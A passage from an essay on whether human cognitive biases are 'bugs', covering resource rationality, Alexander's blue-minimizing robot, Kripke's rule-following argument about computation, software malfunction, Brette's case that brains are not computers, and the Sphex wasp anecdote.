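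Lieder's paper contains a possible answer. Earlier experiments found that incentives make people adjust further from a given number only if they know which way to go. A student who has no idea whether the true figure is higher or lower gains nothing from thinking longer. If that is right, the student's problem is a lack of knowledge, close to what Stanovich calls a mindware gap, and has little to do with saving effort. Results on tired people are also mixed. In earlier work, people with depleted mental resources adjusted less, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that grogginess after being woken at night did not make anchoring worse.

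### Whether any behaviour could count as optimal

In the Everest example, a step cost of two degrees made 80 the best answer. If people had said 89 instead, a step cost of four would have made that the best answer. A researcher who is free to choose the step cost after seeing the data can present almost any estimate between 70 and 100 as optimal, and an observer who sees only the final guess can't tell a high step cost from a preference for the number on the wheel. Lieder and Griffiths' own procedure gives some grounds for this worry. In its last two steps, the researcher compares the model with people's behaviour and, where they differ, revises the assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and starts again.

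The best reply is to fix the penalties in advance, as the bus experiments did with points per second. The theory then predicts a direction of change, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Another reply is that the theory has predicted behaviour nobody had observed. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method that derives the best strategy for a given problem. For low-stakes choices among several bets where one outcome is much more likely than the rest, it produced a heuristic that was new to psychologists. The heuristic is to look only at what each bet pays in the most likely case and take the first that is good enough. A follow-up experiment found that people do use this rule for just that kind of problem. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* offers a smaller example, a model in which stopping after a few mental samples produces anchoring in one task and repetition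 of the last answer in another.

Another point in the theory's favour is that it does not classify every behaviour as optimal. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, and their choice of what to consider next matched the ideal strategy about 55% of the time. In simple perceptual decisions, people collect more evidence than they should.

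Revising a theory after the fact is not wrong in itself. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) argues that a theory built to fit known results can still be falsifiable, provided that someone checks it against later data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly defends resource rationality as a source of testable hypotheses about where people will depart from standard rationality. Lieder and Griffiths themselves call resource rationality a methodological device and say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. I think this modesty makes the method easier to defend but weakens the claim that biases are features, because a good way of finding models doesn't show that the mind it models is well designed.

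Supporters of this view still disagree with one another. Gigerenzer complains that economists redefined Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" as optimisation under constraints, which still assumes that there is an optimum to find. Lieder and Griffiths answer that they ask only for the best rule given what a person has been able to learn about the world. In their section of Chater, Felin and colleagues (2017), *Mind, rationality, and cognition*, the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford interpret all such explanations more modestly, as claims about local improvements only. A small change to the lens or the cornea would probably make the eye worse, but that doesn't make the eye an ideal optical instrument. Marcus's climber is likewise stuck on top of the nearest hill, so a mind could be a kluge and still have biases that no small change would improve.

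### Whether useful is the same as rational

Boudry and colleagues argue that a bias doesn't make a person rational even if it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Thinking that it does is a mistake they call a "locus shift", because it credits the person with the work of natural selection. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years, a prime number, which makes it hard for predators with shorter cycles to track them, but the cicadas didn't reason their way to that number. Superstition may have a similar history. If missing a real cause usually harmed our ancestors more than imagining a false one, selection would have favoured people who saw causes everywhere. Someone's fear of black cats may come from this useful tendency, but the belief behind it is still false, and they still have no good reason to hold it.

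A driver who wears a seat belt doesn't believe that she is about to crash. She knows that a crash is unlikely and that wearing the belt is almost no trouble, so the reasoning behind *F*/(*F* + *M*) is her own. In the black cat case, the same trade-off has instead acted through selection, which has left the person with a distorted belief. An observer who sees only the cautious behaviour can't tell whether it comes from the person's own reasoning or from a distorted belief.

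Haselton and colleagues can answer that by "adaptively rational" they mean only that the mind shows good design for problems our ancestors faced again and again. They deny that departures from logic or accuracy prove it deeply flawed, but they claim no more than that. Their claim survives the objection, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to trust a hunch today, when conditions may have changed. Boudry and colleagues accept two other defences of human reason. People who misread an experimenter's question, or who do well once the numbers come as counts of cases, may not have been irrational at all. And some people who use the recognition heuristic can explain why it works, and drop it when they have reason to, so they deserve the credit.

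The gambler's fallacy shows how this dispute affects the bug model. Roulette players often feel that a number is "due". The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the feeling because, outside casinos, many events really do become more likely the longer they have failed to happen, as sunshine may after a week of rain. Boudry and colleagues reply that we live in a world with casinos, and that a player who has inspected the wheel and taken a course in statistics should know better. They compare him to someone who uses a screwdriver as a crowbar. On this view the pattern-seeking rule has no bug, and the player's fault is to keep using it at the roulette table. A programmer might answer that a program which can't tell when to switch off one of its own rules has a bug one level up. But many experienced gamblers can do this: they still feel that the number is due, and they ignore the feeling.

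## The view that nothing is a bug without a purpose set from outside

Marcus and Gigerenzer disagree about how well the mind does its job, but both assume it has one. Some writers doubt this, because they think a thing can be faulty only relative to a purpose set from outside the mechanism, and nobody set one for human beings. One argument for this view starts from a blog post about an imaginary robot, and another from a technical argument about arithmetic.

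### The blue-minimizing robot

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagines a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the colour values of the image's pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at whatever looked blue, and moves on. Anyone watching would say the robot is trying to rid the world of blue things. They might guess that surgeons use it to kill cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

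If a grey projector in a room casts a blue hologram five metres in front of itself, the robot shoots at the hologram every time it enters. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot ignores the projector because it isn't blue. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things register as blue, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

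Alexander then adds a human-level intelligence that can't see the code and learns about itself only by watching what the robot does. It concludes that it is on a quest against blue. When the lens goes on, it is horrified and can't understand why it no longer has the will to shoot blue objects.

He thinks the confusion began when somebody called the robot a blue-minimizer. In his terms it is a "behavior-executor", a system that carries out fixed responses without representing or pursuing a goal. Getting rid of blue was the Department's goal, and its engineers wrote code that served this goal in places without holograms or trick lenses. Nor does he accept a more complicated goal, such as removing whatever the camera currently registers as blue, except for holograms. With enough exceptions, anyone can fit a goal to any behaviour. (Resource-rational models face the same temptation when a researcher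 can choose the cost of thinking after seeing the data.)

When the robot shoots at a hologram, it is following its code exactly. The Department would call this a bug if terrorists had begun to use holograms, but otherwise probably wouldn't care, even though the robot does the same thing in both cases.

Alexander meant the robot as a metaphor for people. In later posts he argued that we predict one another by assuming goals, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and that we go wrong when we take this assumption literally. A dieter who gives in and eats a cookie may think that some hidden part of him wants to eat cookies. On Alexander's account, seeing the cookie set off an urge, and no part of him has the goal of eating cookies. If a button could remove the urge, he would press it. If all human behaviour were like this, nobody could fall short of their own goals, because they wouldn't have any,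 and the woman who keeps going back to her front door would just be running her code.

A reader who works on control systems objected that Alexander had explained the robot's goal and then wrongly concluded that it had none. A thermostat on a workbench is a switch that responds to temperature, but on a wall it holds the room at a steady temperature, and a candle next to it will make the rest of the room colder. Likewise, wherever lasers destroy blue objects, the robot keeps the number of blue objects near zero. The reader counted that as a goal, even though the robot isn't aware of it, and holograms as a disturbance that the robot can't control.

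Alexander answered with a test. A robot whose goal really was to kill terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to make it build cars, because that change would leave more terrorists alive, whereas the blue robot would let anyone reprogram it.

By this test people seem to have both goals and mere responses. The woman at the door would probably welcome a pill that took away her urge to try the handle, but not one that made her stop minding about burglars. So she has a goal, and the checking serves it badly. Another reader suggested looking at how people judge unfamiliar cases, such as those involving the distant past or strange kinds of beings. If someone's moral views stay fairly consistent across these cases, the views are probably goals. Someone who has rules for only a few common situations is more like the robot.

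The sweeping conclusion that nobody has any goals has a further problem. A reader of the later posts pointed out that if goals are a convenient fiction, beliefs may be one too, since we ascribe both to one another in much the same way. Anyone puzzling over the robot also has the goal of finding out the truth about it, and someone who doubts all goals has to doubt that one too. The reader advised that if human beings fail some strict definition of having goals, we should drop the definition. This doesn't prove that people have goals, because a conclusion can be true even if nobody can consistently argue for it. But it makes the sweeping conclusion hard to defend, though it doesn't count against the narrower claim that much of what people do serves no goal of theirs.

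### Multiplying and "nultiplying"

The philosopher Saul Kripke reached a similar conclusion about machines by a different argument. He sketched it in a long footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in largely unpublished lectures in 1984. Two good expositions are Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) and Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016).

Kripke mainly argues against the version of functionalism on which being in a mental state means being in a certain state of a program. If somebody asks you for thirteen times fourteen and you say "a hundred and eighty-two", this kind of functionalist holds that your brain has run a subroutine for multiplying. Kripke asks what makes it a subroutine for *multiplying*.

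It can't be that the subroutine gives the right product for every pair of numbers. A brain has limited storage, and no machine with limited storage can do that. Nor does it help to say that your brain is running an ideal program with unlimited storage, because any physical thing that runs such a program will sometimes go wrong and will eventually wear out. Your actual answers match multiplication only up to a point, and they match other functions just as well. Burgess calls one of these nultiplication:

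$$x \,\text{nult}\, y = \begin{cases} xy & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *N* is so large that nobody will ever have to multiply by it. (He suggests a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. That may be too small, since the computers that encrypt web traffic multiply numbers hundreds of digits long, but it is easy to pick a bigger one.) Every multiplication you have ever done fits nultiplication too.

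You might reply that with unlimited memory and no breakdowns, you would give the product of any two numbers, and never 0. But suppose a machine receives the inputs *N* and 2. Whether it has broken down depends on what you take it to be:

| Output for *N* and 2 | If the machine is a multiplier | If the machine is a nultiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2*N* | working | broken |
| 0 | broken | working |

To find out what the machine would do if it never broke down, you have to know which outputs are breakdowns. That depends on which column applies, which was the original question. As Buechner describes the circle, we can idealise a machine's behaviour only if we know what function it computes, and we can know that only by idealising its behaviour.

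Burgess's crucial point is that "x is malfunctioning" states a relation between an object and a program, though it looks like a description of the object alone, as "x is hot" is. The full claim is "x is malfunctioning if we take it to be running program y". The physical facts arguably settle whether that claim is true for any program you name, but they don't determine which program to name.

Some machines seem to compute one thing but actually compute another. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram searches through very small Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) for ones that add 1 to a number. One gives the right answer for every input up to 6 and then turns 7 into 9. Another works for every input up to 62 and then turns 63 into 72, so testing it only up to 62 would miss the error. Wolfram calls these errors bugs, but only relative to the formula *n*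 + 1, which he chose himself.

We can ask the designers of an ordinary computer what it is meant to do. The philosopher Edward Feser defends Kripke's argument in a blog post, *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012). A reader of the post gave the example of a pocket calculator that shows "Error" when a sum gets too big. It could be an adding machine that fails on large numbers or a machine that perfectly does something slightly different from adding, and the manufacturer knows which.

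Kripke asks us to imagine an object that just fell from the sky, with no manufacturer to ask. A brain is in the same position, since no human designed it and functionalists generally don't think a god did. Burgess adds that even if a god had, we would need the god to tell us the plan. According to Feser, Buechner also argues that natural selection can't replace the designer, because for any program it might have given us, there is another with equal survival value.

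### Ways out of the circle

Several of Feser's readers said that anyone who understands computers could answer Kripke by looking inside the machine. One, a former programmer, said that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could certainly work out what it was doing. This is a good reply, but a limited one. A machine that nultiplies would presumably need some part that compares its inputs with *N*, and if nobody can find such a part, nultiplication is a poor guess about what it does.

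A 32-bit chip can hold whole numbers up to 4,294,967,295. If it adds 1 to that, its wiring makes it return 0, as a car's mileage counter rolls over. Going by the wiring alone, this is not a mistake, because the chip is correctly doing a kind of arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 4,294,967,295. To say instead that it does ordinary addition and sometimes overflows, you have to know what its designers wanted.

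Another answer is that you are multiplying because multiplication is the simplest function that fits your answers. Scientists often choose between hypotheses this way. Kripke replied that nobody has worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that the sceptic can reinterpret any human measure. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis answer that some distinctions exist in nature whatever humans think, and that our practice settles on one of them, much as a diamond-cutter's imprecise taps split a crystal along a plane that was already in it. Burgess says he can respond to this only with an "incredulous stare".

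Feser thinks purposes built into nature would solve the problem, but that a materialist can't accept them. The philosophers Koons and Pruss similarly base the idea of normal functioning on the natural powers of things, as Aristotle did. Most people who think of the mind as a program would not accept this view of nature, even to solve the problem.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual explanation of how a physical thing can compute a function needs only a minor and natural addition to avoid the circularity.

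Avoiding this circle requires a definition of normal operation that doesn't mention the function. For a calculator, the definition might list physical conditions, such as a charged battery, a moderate temperature and intact connections, but somebody still has to decide which conditions count as normal. One of Feser's readers asked who is to say that a machine wasn't designed to add when dry and blow its circuits when submerged in water. Engineers do design fuses to blow, so the suggestion is less silly than it sounds.

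For a brain, the list might start with oxygen and sleep, but it's less clear whether it should include calm. The woman's checking may be a malfunction if her brain operates normally only when she is calm, but it may be part of the program if her brain also operates normally when she is anxious.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the argument proves. Kripke believed that it applied to every form of functionalism. Burgess can't see how it would apply to the versions that define a belief or a pain by its typical causes and effects, which have no ideal program for the brain to fall short of. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the argument to computers themselves. He writes that unless someone solves the problem, we may never know just what computers are. One solution would be to let a computer's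 user stipulate what it computes, but he leaves open which user that should be. Some readers will see his conclusion as a discovery, and others as a sign that the argument has gone wrong somewhere, since engineers seem to know well enough what computers are.

### Whether a rock runs every program

Hilary Putnam, who first proposed the program version of functionalism, later abandoned it and went further than Kripke, arguing in a 1988 book that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. If he is right, we learn nothing by calling the mind a program with bugs, because a rock runs the same program and the debugged version too.

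Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before replying to it.

1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide this time into seven one-minute stretches. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. Call the group of states that it passes through in the first minute *s*₁, in the second *s*₂, and so on.
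2. Take a program that switches back and forth between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through *abababa*, which matches the program exactly.

The same trick works for any program without inputs, over any length of time. Chalmers objects that the match covers only what actually happened. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into a quite different state. And if the program also has a rule for going from C to D, nothing about the rock corresponds to that rule. Like Rescorla's lift, an object that runs a program has to be able to make even the transitions that never come up. Chalmers doesn't object to the groupings, though they look artificial, because he thinks it would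 be hard to say precisely which groupings are natural.

Chalmers then tries to rescue Putnam's argument. He asks what you would have to add to an object to make it run any program you like, and finds that the answer depends on the kind of program:

| Kind of program | What is enough to run it |
|---|---|
| No inputs | A part that moves reliably through a sequence of states (a clock) and a part that stays where you set it (a dial) |
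| Inputs and outputs | The right outputs for every input, plus a dial and a record of all inputs so far |
| Inputs, outputs, and states with many separate parts | Separate physical parts that can vary independently and that affect one another as the program requires |

One machine might print 0 whatever number you type, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If you add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it counts as running the second machine's program, even though it never checks for primes. This result is still uncomfortable, so Chalmers moves to programs whose states have many separate parts. Very few objects, and no rocks, have the right structure to run a complicated program of this kind.

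So which programs a brain runs is a matter of fact. But Chalmers leaves open whether an object still runs a program if it fails to make a required transition in "extraordinary environmental circumstances", and this brings back Kripke's problem. If he allows no exceptions, an object that can break runs only programs that include its breakdowns, so nothing it does can be an error. If he allows some, somebody has to say which circumstances are extraordinary.

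### Whether software can malfunction

Software has designers, so it should be easy to say what counts as a bug in it, but philosophers disagree about that too. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) starts with manufactured things, which can go wrong in two ways. A starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car, and we call it faulty because other motors of the same type do better. A camera that gets hot enough to burn the photographer can still do its job of taking good pictures, but it has a harmful side effect that other cameras avoid.

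They argue that a copy of a program can't be faulty in either way, because there are no better copies of the same program to compare it with. Suppose a programmer means to write *x* × *y* but types *x* + *y*. Unless the hardware fails, every copy will add equally well. The programmer made a mistake, but strictly speaking we should judge the copies as adding programs, and as adding programs they are perfect.

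Floridi and colleagues allow one loose sense in which a program, rather than a single copy of it, can go wrong. They imagine a word processor that restarts whenever a user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and then indents the text. If a rival with the same features doesn't do this, the first program has an avoidable side effect. But this compares two designs for the same job, so the fault is again in the design.

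People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how far to blame the machine. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero classified the ways a computing system can go wrong and included errors of design. Dewhurst replied in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that an error by someone else, such as a programmer, can't make a computer in good physical order miscompute. This is close to Turing's point that a machine in perfect working order can still print "0 = 1".

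De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, dispute the claim that every failure not due to hardware is a design error. They say it assumes that software engineers have complete control over what the machine does and that a piece of software is a self-contained unit. Neither is true of modern software. It has become too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and other programs play a part in making and running it. So its performance can vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. De Haas's summary of the paper adds that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it.

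An example from Floridi and colleagues arguably supports this criticism. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file the operating system needed to start up. Several thousand computers wouldn't start. Floridi and colleagues reasonably blame the game's design, since its engineers should have checked the name. But the file was harmful only because another company had chosen the same name, and nobody could have found the problem by reading the game's code alone.

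Comparing copies also helps to separate two kinds of human error. Compulsive checkers do worse than the many people who lock the door once and drive off, so we can compare them with others of their kind, as we can with the starter motor. The framing effect is more like *x* + *y*, because so many people show it that there are hardly any unaffected people to compare them with. Anyone who calls it a fault therefore has to appeal to a design or a standard.

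### Whose intention counts

Both sides in the software dispute need to know what somebody wanted the program to do. The line *x* + *y* is a bug if the programmer meant to multiply and correct if she meant to add. A bug is therefore a mismatch between the code and someone's intention, and for human behaviour we have to ask whose intention counts. Parents who taught their daughter always to check the door may be pleased that she went back, while her employer, who wants her at work by nine, may not be.

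The strictest version of the view says that a thing's purpose must always come from outside it. But a programmer's intentions depend on her brain, which nobody designed. Kripke, in his book on Wittgenstein, asks what makes it true that you mean multiplication when you say "times", and not some other function that gives the same answers in every case you have worked out. If only an outside designer could settle what someone means, programmers would have no definite intentions for their programs to fall short of, and software would have no bugs. If a programmer can have a definite intention without a designer, so can the woman at the door. She intended to drive to work, and by that standard her fourth trip back to the handle is a fault.

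So the purpose has to come from outside the faulty process, but it can come from the same person. On this view, the participants in the rationality workshops, who write lists of their own bugs, are using the word correctly, but they can't say the items were bugs before anybody minded them. A neighbour who only watches the woman from his window can't tell whether she has a bug, because different combinations of aims and faults could send her back to the door just as often. He would have to ask her what she was trying to do.

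## The view that brains are not programmed machines

Even if Kripke is right that the physical facts don't settle which program a brain runs, the brain could still be running one. The Paris neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further in *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), arguing that brains are not programmable at all, so talk of their programs is a misleading metaphor. If he is right, human errors are not literally bugs, because brains have no instructions that could be faulty.

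### Who would do the programming

Brette defines a computer as something a user can program by giving it instructions that change what it does. Anyone who calls the brain a computer therefore has to say what its program is and who can change it. The usual candidate for the program is the set of synaptic weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette considers who or what the programmer could be.

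Brette concludes that people who say evolution programmed the brain are describing intelligent design, not Darwinism. Programming means writing instructions to achieve a goal, and natural selection has no goal. The genome also doesn't contain a list of connection weights or even a rough map of the brain. It specifies proteins and constrains how the body develops, so a mutation might produce a bigger brain or a different fold, but it won't add a connection between two particular neurons.

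The other candidate for the brain's programmer is the brain itself, through learning. Brette answers that learning follows its own rules and can't make arbitrary changes. His earlier paper, *Brains as Computers* (2022), points out that an imaginary engineer might rewire a cat's brain so that it could play chess, but the cat can't do this to itself. The same paper mentions one scientist, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who could call the brain a computer without contradiction because he believed that a separate mind programmed it. Few neuroscientists would now share that belief.

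Brette makes a similar case against the word "machine". In the summary of his talk *Brains beyond computers*, he defines a machine as "an artifact made by someone for a purpose using knowledge and planning". He finds it ironic that scientists who wanted to keep God out of the study of the mind still use the word.

These arguments work well against the literal claim that evolution programmed us, but less well against the idea that a program describes us. Rescorla's lift could run on a fixed set of switches that nobody can reprogram, and its table of 16 entries would still describe it correctly. An animal could likewise follow a rule that nobody wrote. So if computers have to be programmable, the lack of a programmer is a reason not to call brains computers, but it isn't a reason to deny that they have programs in Rescorla's sense. Without a programmer, though, the program is harder to find.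 *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes computers built by engineers, who knew in advance which physical quantity stands for what, from natural systems, where scientists start without knowing this.

People are also easier to program than cats, since a volunteer in a laboratory can learn in about a minute to press the left key for red and the right key for green, and then to do the reverse. In 2022 Brette allowed that an educated person who carries out a multiplication procedure may be a computer in a literal but trivial sense. In the book he says that not even a person can be one. His earlier position seems better, and it barely weakens his argument about brains, because we learn nothing about how a volunteer's brain recognises red from the way she follows spoken instructions.

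### Two meanings of "computer"

Some researchers think this disagreement is only about words. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that brains are computers in one common sense of the word and not in another. In computer science, a computer is any physical apparatus that could in theory compute every function for which an algorithm exists, and brains seem to qualify. In everyday use, a computer is something like a laptop. Brains don't work like laptops, which have a central processor and separate units for short-term and long-term storage, and which process strings of 0s and 1s mostly in sequence. The philosopher Kate Finley makes a similar distinction in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors* (2025).

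Brette rejects the argument that the brain is a computer because it could, in theory, compute anything. A heap of transistors could too, if somebody wired it up properly, and nobody calls the heap a computer. The same objection answers a popular argument based on a 1943 result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They showed that a network of simplified on-off neurons can carry out any logical function, but only if somebody chooses the right connection strengths, and in their case the modeller chooses them.

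A better argument that brains are computers in the computer scientists' sense is that a person, given enough time and paper, can carry out any program by hand without being rewired, which the heap of transistors cannot do. But this shows only what people can do deliberately, not that catching a ball or feeling unsure about a lock works the same way. Finley thinks the broad sense of "computer" makes the claim about brains true but nearly useless, because on a loose enough reading a thermometer computes too.

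The philosopher Corey Maley thinks both definitions are too strict. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he points out that engineers used to calculate with slide rules, which nobody can program and which can't compute everything. He proposes that a thing computes if it contains physical representations and a mechanism changes them by responding only to the property that does the representing. A digital machine might store the number 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and none for each 0, and an analog machine might store it as a single charge of 86 volts. Changing those voltages in the right way is computing, but painting the circuit red isn't, because its colour doesn't represent the number.

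Maley's biological example is a moth that bats hunt. The louder a bat's cries, the faster certain neurons in the moth fire. When they fire slowly, the moth steers away from the sound, and when they fire fast, it makes wild evasive moves, such as shutting its wings. The firing rate represents how near the bat is, and the moth's nervous system responds to that rate, so by Maley's test the nervous system computes. He thinks brains are probably analog computers, and much of what neurons do, such as staying alive, isn't computing.

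On this account, having a program is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a computer. Maley says a lift steps through states but isn't a computer, because its states don't represent anything, while a slide rule computes without a program. Delvigne, Fedorec and Garza, in their part of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), also call living things analog computers, but their definition of computation is looser than Maley's. They define it as turning inputs and internal states into functional outputs, which a kidney does.

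### Software, files and spare parts

A second group of objections concerns how brains are built. In an ordinary computer, the program is separate from the machinery. The New Atlantis' *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* gives the example of Microsoft Word, which works the same way on Windows and Apple machines even though they use entirely different instructions to run it. Brette, following the neuroscientist Anthony Bell, says that a brain has no such division, because the synaptic weights that are supposed to be the program change as the brain works, and so does everything that is supposed to run it.

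That is a good reason to doubt that the mind is software that could be copied to another machine. It doesn't rule out a program in Rescorla's sense, because a table can include the changes. But the table quickly becomes enormous. Suppose ten parts of the lift could each be worn or unworn, and every combination affected how it moved. The lift's 4 states would become 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096, and the table's 16 entries would become 16,384. A human brain has more than a hundred trillion connections that change with use. A complete table for it might be accurate, but nobody could write it or learn anything from it.

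The objection that people have no stored files is weaker. Finley notes that a laptop has memory units that only store things, and that it can recover the original exactly from its codes. Human memories are spread over brain regions that also do other work, and the brain's codes are approximate. These differences count only against comparing the brain to a laptop, because a computer can run a neural network that spreads its memories over many connections without giving any memory its own address.

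Brains also build and rebuild themselves. *The brain, in theory*, Brette's summary of the book, describes the brain as "a self-organized, developing community of living entities". The philosopher Daniel Nicholson, whom Brette cites, compares an organism to a stream, which lasts only as long as matter keeps flowing through it. Machines are different, since a lift doesn't grow its own cables. But if engineers replaced every part of the lift over ten years, it would still follow the same table. The objection therefore counts against calling the brain a machine, but not against saying it follows a program.

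This view is a problem for the idea of a "bug". A programmer can correct one line of code because the other lines stay the same. In a brain, the process that repairs one part also changes the parts around it. Something like this happens to the woman at her front door. If repeated checking makes her memories of the lock less vivid, then she is in a different condition on her fourth trip back than on her first, and "find the faulty line and change it" is a poor description of what a therapist has to do.

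### Control without steps

The strongest objection to the word "program" comes from the way bodies interact with their surroundings. Brette borrows the philosopher Tim van Gelder's example of the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weights spin with the engine. When it speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open it. The governor keeps the engine at a steady speed without going through a list of steps. Brette says that an algorithm must break down into a finite set of basic operations, and that many orderly processes don't. The planets, for example, follow laws without running the program an astronomer might use to simulate them.

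The claim that a person runs a program is informative only if it implies that her behaviour divides into a manageable number of distinct states and steps. A defender could use the word more loosely and say that the governor follows the program "if too fast, close the valve", but if any regular behaviour counts, the planets have programs too. Some human behaviour, such as long division, probably does divide into distinct steps. A fielder who keeps the ball at a constant angle looks more like the governor, which adjusts continuously.

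*In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) collects proposals from eight groups of researchers. One group describes the brain as a control system that acts to regulate its own inputs. Another compares it to patterns, such as whirlpools, that persist only while energy flows through them. Others propose resonance, or an antenna with the same structure at every scale.

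The resonance group uses a quantity called tau, which is the size of a gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a ball is 20 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second, tau is 4 seconds. A catcher can perceive tau from how fast the ball's image grows, without working out the ball's distance or speed. Such examples make a program of inner calculations look unnecessary, at least for catching.

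The eight groups agree that the computer metaphor is under strain, but not on what should replace it. One calls its alternative "radical embodied computation", which keeps the word "computation" but changes its definition. Mangalam and Kelty-Stephen admit in their introduction that the new metaphors have a long way to go. Of these, the control system seems the most useful for explaining human error. If a thermostat's heater somehow cooled the thermometer, the reading would fall for as long as the heater ran, so the heater would never switch off. If checking lowers the woman's confidence, she is in much the same position, and the trouble lies in the loop between her acts and her memory, not in any one instruction.

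### The wasp at the burrow

For decades the standard example of a programmed animal was a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow and paralyses a cricket to feed her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that this once happened forty times in a row, and compared it to the subroutines in a computer's memory. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that only looks intelligent.

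Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the wasp anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. A few lines later, Fabre described a second colony of the same species whose wasps soon stopped repeating the routine and dragged the cricket straight in. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, included a similar result in the same paragraph as the anecdote. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Later researchers kept getting mixed results.

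| Who did the test | What the wasps did |
|---|---|
| Fabre (1879) | In one colony, a wasp repeated the visit 40 times; in another, wasps stopped after a few |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham (1900) | One wasp, on three days, repeated it 4, 4 and 7 times before dragging the prey in |
| Baerends (1941) | A related species repeated it up to 20 times, then stopped |
| Teschner (1959) | Another related species stopped after 3 or 4 |
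| Brockmann (1985) | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 broke off and dragged the prey in, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The story has some basis, because 12 of Brockmann's wasps repeated the visit for as long as the test went on. But the visit often has a use. Some wasps need to go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can get stuck. On sandy slopes the prey slides away on its own. Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar six times on a slope. On the seventh attempt the wasp gripped it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

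Wasps may still run programs, since "Inspect again, but after several failures try something else" is also a program and fits the evidence better than an endless loop does. But the evidence does undermine the lesson people took from *Sphex*, that an animal which looks sensible is really following one fixed routine and can't notice when the routine isn't working.

### Why the comparison survives its critics

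Keijzer suggests that the story lasted because it suited both sides of an old argument. Fabre, who rejected evolution, used it to separate instinct from mind, while Wooldridge used it to argue that human intelligence is mechanical as well. Keijzer's second, more speculative reason is that people stop seeing something as an agent once somebody has complete control of it, as the experimenter in the story seems to have.

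Finley looks for the explanation in language. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that perception and movement are part of thinking and don't merely supply it with data, so they have good reason to avoid the computer metaphor. Yet Lawrence Barsalou, one of the best known, writes in a single chapter of "online" and "offline" processing, "outputs", "architecture" and the "encoding" of memories. Finley argues that people understand abstract things by mapping them onto familiar ones, so thinking about the mind makes them think of computers too. Theories that fit the computer metaphor then seem natural before anyone has weighed the evidence.

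This is plausible, but most of the evidence for such mappings comes from the way people talk, and people can use an expression without believing what it implies, as astronomers do when they talk about sunrise. Finley's explanation also relies on embodied cognition itself, so the people whose resistance she wants to explain have little reason to accept her explanation.

### What would decide the matter

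In *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (The Transmitter, December 2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela were still debating whether to speak of computation in the brain at all. No single finding can settle the question while people mean different things by "computation", but each meaning can be tested separately.

The brain is a computer in Brette's sense only if some process can rewrite parts of it in any way whatsoever while the rest stays fixed. Researchers have found no such parts, and what they know about learning makes it unlikely that they will.

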